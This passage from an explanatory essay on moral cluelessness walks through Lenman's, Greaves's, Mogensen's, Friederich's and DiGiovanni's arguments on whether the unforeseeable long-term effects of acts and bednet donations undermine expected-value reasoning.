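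An overseer can sometimes rank two plans without knowing the average loss, even when the plans change the tail. If one plan prevents 10% of the losses in every outbreak and another prevents 20% for the same price, the second is better. But if the second plan costs $1 billion more, it is worth buying only when the average loss is above $10 billion, so the overseer must again decide whether the tail exponent is 1.1 or 1.2.

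## Everyday acts with unforeseeable effects on the far future

A government can compare two warehouses without knowing how bad the next pandemic will be, because its choice doesn't change the pandemic. Everyday acts are harder to compare if even a trivial one can change the far future, because each option then leads to a different future that nobody can foresee. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

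### Who gets born

James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong entirely because of its consequences. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller (2020) quotes Lenman's main example. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have been born.

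Angie needn't have been unusual to be an ancestor of Hitler. His family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must appear many times. According to Shiller, most people of that era who had any descendants in the 20th century were ancestors of Hitler.

Much smaller acts can also change who is born. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a shift of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is born, who leads a different life and has different descendants, so the change grows over the generations.

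The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of everyday acts fade with time, and Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identities an act affects should grow from one generation to the next. Random good and bad effects rarely cancel out completely, though other philosophers have hoped they do. If an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total has a standard deviation of √1,000,000 = 1,000. The total's average distance from zero is about 800 units, and the chance that it is exactly zero is about 1 in 1,250.

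### An advantage of 1 in a spread of 1,000

Suppose that helping the old lady is better than walking past by 1 unit, counting only the foreseeable effects. The unforeseeable effects add a further difference between the two acts, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The probability that helping turns out better is then

Φ(1/1,000) ≈ 0.5004

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Helping turns out better only 50.04% of the time, but its expected advantage is still 1 + 0 = 1.

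Greaves accepts Lenman's point that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that either act will have better consequences. But a person can still choose the act with the better *expected* consequences. The unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the expected difference between the acts, even though they almost certainly account for most of the actual difference.

Realized outcomes would be almost useless for detecting this advantage. If each trial revealed the full difference between helping and walking past, detecting the advantage would take about 8 × 1,000²/1² = 8 million independent trials. The multiplier is 8 instead of Lehr's 16 because the standard deviation of 1,000 already describes the difference between the two acts. Nobody can run even one such trial, because that would require replaying history with the other choice.

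Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is a fact about what the other choice would have led to. Suppose someone helps an old lady instead of going to the pub. Had they gone to the pub, they might have arrived at one moment or a millisecond later, and different people might have been born as a result. Nothing about the choice to go to the pub settles which would have happened. If Hájek is right, there is no realized difference between the two acts for any amount of data to reveal.

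Probabilities avoid this difficulty, and Hájek considers whether they could rescue consequentialism. In one of his examples, a psychopath could connect a doomsday device that would go off if a fair coin landed heads. If he doesn't connect it, there is no fact about whether billions of people would have died if he had. But connecting it would still be terrible, because it would have a 50% chance of killing them.

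Averages also show why a habit of helping can be worthwhile even when no single act is reliably beneficial. In a reply to Lenman that Shiller summarizes, Joanna Burch-Brown argued that people can know something about the typical consequences of a *type* of action. If 4 million people each help someone, and the effects of their acts are independent and add up, the total has a mean of 4 million and a standard deviation of 2 million, so it is about 98% likely to be positive. Independence is a generous assumption when all these acts affect the same future, and the calculation also requires the unforeseeable effects to average zero or close to it.

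### Mirror-image evidence

Ignorance alone doesn't show that this mean is zero. In the example, a mean of −1, only a thousandth of the standard deviation, would cancel the advantage of helping.

Greaves argues that the evidence is symmetric between the two acts. Helping the old lady might lead, through some long chain of events, to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every such story there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her has that result. Let p be the probability that the dictator comes to power only if someone helps her, and q the probability that he comes to power only if nobody does. If he does D units of harm, this possibility changes the expected advantage of helping by

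(q − p) × D

This is zero when p = q, however large D is, but when D is large, even a tiny difference between p and q can matter. If D is 10 billion and p exceeds q by one in a billion, the expected advantage falls by 10 units.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) describes, for another purpose, an example from the philosopher James M. Joyce that shows how symmetric evidence differs from mere ignorance. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn. For every coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the urn holds another that lands heads 30% of the time, and the same goes for every other bias. Nobody knows the drawn coin's bias, but the probability of heads is exactly 50% because the biases come in opposite pairs. A person who knew nothing about where the coin came from would be just as ignorant of its bias, but would lack this reason for saying 50%.

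Lenman had anticipated an appeal to symmetry and objected that it depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favor any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers, as Greaves shows in a set of slides with the example of drawing a book from a shelf. The probability of a red cover is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if they are red, green, blue, yellow and "something else". Many philosophers have rejected the principle for this reason.

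Greaves replies that such cases refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. Statisticians often start with a "flat" prior, meaning they treat the possibilities alike before seeing any data. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds to trust a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is after a test. They also couldn't object to someone deciding, for no reason, that helping the old lady was 90% likely to be the choice that produces the dictator.

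The old-lady case also seems to avoid the problem with the book. Anyone who divides a story about helping into more detailed versions can divide its mirror image in the same way, so the two probabilities stay equal. But the harms must have a finite expected value, because symmetry alone doesn't give a mean of zero when the expectation is undefined, as in the Pasadena game.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, objects that the symmetry isn't exact. A person who helps the old lady is more likely to become her friend, or to fall in love with her son. Greaves's definitions allow for this, because they count an effect as foreseeable if the act clearly changes its probability, even if the effect remains very unlikely. Friederich proposes a looser test, under which a case is harmless if there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of either act to be substantially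 better than the other's. The mean difference can then be nonzero, as long as it is smaller than the foreseeable advantage.

Shiller defends a version of Moore's idea that effects fade, and it doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the probability of drawing any card afterward. If many physical events are truly random, centuries of them may shuffle the future in a similar way. Richard's choice affected the probability that Hitler himself would be born, but perhaps not the probability that someone like him would be.

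If this is right, an everyday act barely changes the probabilities of important events in the far future. But a tiny change can still matter if enough is at stake. Shiller gives a 10⁻²⁰ change in the probability of a genocide as an example of an effect that isn't massive. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of human extinction by the same amount could be worth 100 billion times as much as saving a billion lives. Anyone who accepts such stakes still needs symmetric evidence to conclude that the remaining effects average zero.

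### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness and argues that they pose no real problem for decisions. In "complex" cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the alternative's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Mogensen reports an estimate that saving the life of a child under five costs about $4,500. Such estimates include the benefit to the child but leave out most effects on everyone else. In the slides, Greaves values the child's life at about 60 years in good health and thinks the total of the other effects is almost certainly larger.

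The most obvious of these effects is on population. A child who survives adds one person and may later have children, but parents may have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive. Mogensen cites some studies in which this fall in births fully offsets the lives saved and others in which it offsets only some of them. Even if researchers settled that question, they would still disagree about whether a larger population is good, because more people strain the environment but also produce more inventions. Foreign donations may also reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

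The reasons to expect more inventions differ from the reasons to expect environmental damage in more than direction, so these considerations don't necessarily balance.

Suppose the evidence allows the mean of the unforeseeable effects to lie anywhere from −5 to +5. If the foreseeable advantage of donating is 1, the expected advantage could be anything from −4 to +6, so its sign is undetermined. With other numbers, the sign could be determined.

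| Foreseeable advantage | Possible mean of the unforeseeable effects | Expected advantage | Is the sign settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −5 to +5 | −4 to +6 | No |
| 3 | −5 to +5 | −2 to +8 | No |
| 10 | −5 to +5 | +5 to +15 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.5 to +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes |

The table omits the standard deviation of 1,000 because it doesn't affect the expected advantage. In the earlier model's terms, that spread is luck, while a wrong estimate of the mean is bias. Repetition doesn't reduce bias, so it doesn't help here as it did with the 4 million helpful people. If the average effect of a donation is −5, 4 million donations will almost certainly do harm.

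### A single best guess

The simplest response is to estimate the mean anyway. On this view, a rational person always assigns some probability to every possibility and should choose the act with the highest expected value by those probabilities. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen calls it the "Naïve Response". Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes it as an instruction to "run the numbers" and pick the best option.

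If a donor's best guess is that the unforeseeable effects average 0, the donation has an expected advantage of 1 and the donor should make it. If the guess is −2, the expected advantage is −1 and the donor should keep the money. Two people with the same evidence could reasonably make either guess. Choosing the middle of the range because nothing favors either end would apply the principle of indifference again, without the mirror-image evidence that made the principle plausible in the old lady's case.

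An imprecise guess can still be useful. According to DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, Lewis argues that people's intuitions about which acts are better are at least slightly more reliable than chance, which would be enough to pick an option. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can check this for consequences as a whole, and that the intuitions may partly reflect biases in which possibilities people think of. This objection is strong for the far future, because forecasters improve by learning how their forecasts turned out, and that feedback doesn't exist here.

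### Many probabilities at once

Mogensen argues that such weak evidence doesn't justify any single set of probabilities. A rational person may instead hold a collection of them, one for each reasonable way of reading the evidence. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities.

Choosing an act then requires a new rule. Mogensen defends the maximality rule, under which one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value according to *every* set of probabilities in the collection. An act is permissible if no alternative is better. If the expected advantage of donating ranges from −4 to +6, donating is neither better nor worse than not donating.

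The two options aren't tied either. If they were, any extra benefit would make donating better. But raising the foreseeable advantage from 1 to 3 only shifts the range to −2 to +8, so the sign is still undetermined.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, generally consider the bednets a far better use of money. But Mogensen argues that nearly all of the expected difference between the two donations comes from their long-term effects, and that some reasonable probabilities favor Make-A-Wish. Someone who cares only about doing the most good therefore doesn't have to prefer the bednets.

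Mogensen concedes that nobody can prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be this spread out, and relies on intuition for that step. The maximality rule also has an awkward result, pointed out by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the probability of rain could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if the day stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if the day stays dry. Each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$7.50 and $12.50, so the rule allows a person to refuse both when they are offered one after the other, even though accepting both guarantees a $5 gain.

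Greaves also considers imprecise probabilities, but wants to explain why complex cluelessness feels so uncomfortable. If both options were simply permissible, a donor could pick one at random and feel fine. Greaves suggests that it may instead be *indeterminate* which option is permissible. The donor would then want to do what is permissible, but there would be no settled fact about what that is.

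Greaves then raises a doubt about this explanation. Choosing a career, having children and giving up caffeine also involve competing reasons that are hard to weigh, yet most people make these decisions without feeling paralyzed. Either donors worry too much, or conflicting reasons don't cause their discomfort.

### Coincidences and regular effects

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. Apparently simple cases can have systematic effects. Helping the old lady may encourage onlookers to be kind, or it may make a waiting driver impatient and careless. These possible effects give reasons for and against helping that are not symmetrical.

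But the effects may be small. If they could shift the mean by at most 0.1 in either direction, the expected advantage of helping would be between 0.9 and 1.1. Simple and complex cases would then differ in degree, depending on how large the uncertainty about the mean is relative to the foreseeable advantage.

Friederich explains the difference with an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A causal link is *sensitive* if small changes in the circumstances would break it, and *insensitive* if it would survive them. Flipping a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room, so that link is insensitive. If helping the old lady leads two strangers to meet and have a son named Max, the link between helping her and Max's birth is extremely sensitive, because countless other things also had to happen exactly as they did.

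Friederich argues that simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive links, while complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive ones. This fits the symmetry argument, because an effect that occurs through a sensitive link depends on an enormous number of coincidences, and nobody has a reason to expect it from one act more than from another. An insensitive link produces similar effects in many circumstances, so people can have reasons to expect them.

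Simple cluelessness and sensitive causation don't always occur together, as Friederich acknowledges. Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road with no sign. Her choice will determine whether she catches it, and small changes in the weather or the traffic won't alter that. Yet her cluelessness is simple, because her evidence is the same for both roads. A case is therefore simple because the evidence is symmetric, and sensitive causation is only a common reason for that symmetry.

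Friederich uses the idea to sort the worries about donating bednets. The donation might save a child who, through many coincidences, becomes a brutal military leader, but a donor can ignore this possibility because the link is so sensitive. Donors can't ignore regular side effects for the same reason, but researchers can study them. The charity evaluator GiveWell has examined whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distort local markets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich answers the fear that saving lives will lead to overpopulation and ecological collapse by pointing out that life expectancy and child mortality have improved greatly since writers predicted such catastrophes in the 1940s and 1960s.

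Such research can narrow the possible range of the mean. If the range narrows from ±5 to ±0.5, the expected advantage becomes clearly positive. But studies can measure only effects that have already appeared, and Mogensen's argument depends mainly on effects centuries away.

Greaves has suggested that donors respond to complex cluelessness by choosing projects that aim to improve the far future directly. Friederich doubts that this avoids the problem, because such projects can also backfire in systematic ways. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might weaken efforts to cut emissions. Reducing nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more attractive, because the other side would have fewer weapons left to retaliate with. Learning from experience is also harder with these projects than with bednets, since a trial could itself cause some of the harm.

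### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far, the donor has known which considerations to weigh. The cardiologists who prescribed encainide missed a consideration, and a trial revealed their mistake, but no trial can show an act's effects on the far future.

*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) examines the problem that people never think of some possible outcomes and can picture others only vaguely. In DiGiovanni's method, a person lists the outcomes they can think of, plus a "catch-all" for everything else. They then divide each vague outcome into more specific versions, give each version a value, and calculate the expected value of each act under every reasonable set of probabilities. One act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

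For example, "the population grows" might be worth +10 if it mainly leads to more inventions and −10 if it mainly damages the environment. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and if they are reversed, it is −6. If the donation causes this growth and has a foreseeable advantage of 1, its expected advantage is between −5 and +7, even before considering the catch-all.

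DiGiovanni argues that the unknown possibilities may not cancel out as the stories about the dictator do, because a new discovery can break the symmetry. If a donor learns of an unexpected way bednets do harm, this may be evidence of other undiscovered harms, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is. The possibilities people think of are also a biased sample, because someone eager to act may mostly notice reasons for acting, while a more cautious person may mostly notice dangers.

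DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone an act affects, however far away they are, gives nobody a reason to prefer one act over another. But people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on the total consequences.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill reject the starting point. As DiGiovanni summarizes their position, being unaware of some possibilities doesn't hinder calculating expected value any more than ordinary uncertainty does. DiGiovanni replies that a gambler can at least describe the outcomes of a bet before weighing them, while a donor can't do this for the far future.

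*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a critical response to DiGiovanni, argues that it is unclear when a person's understanding becomes too coarse to justify a best guess. People are unaware of some possibilities in every decision, and they usually trust their judgment anyway. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison becomes unjustified when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. This test is usable in the numerical example, where the sign depends on which probabilities the donor picks, but it is much harder to apply to the catch-all, because the donor has to decide how large an effect the unknown possibilities could have.

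Other philosophers avoid estimating the total. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* proposes beginning with the reasons for and against a particular act instead of its effect on the welfare of the whole world. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops rules for setting aside the consequences a person is clueless about. If a donor does this with the bednets, only the foreseeable advantage of 1 remains, and the donation is the better choice. The donor no longer has to claim that the other effects average zero, but still has to explain why it is reasonable to ignore effects that may be much larger than the ones counted.
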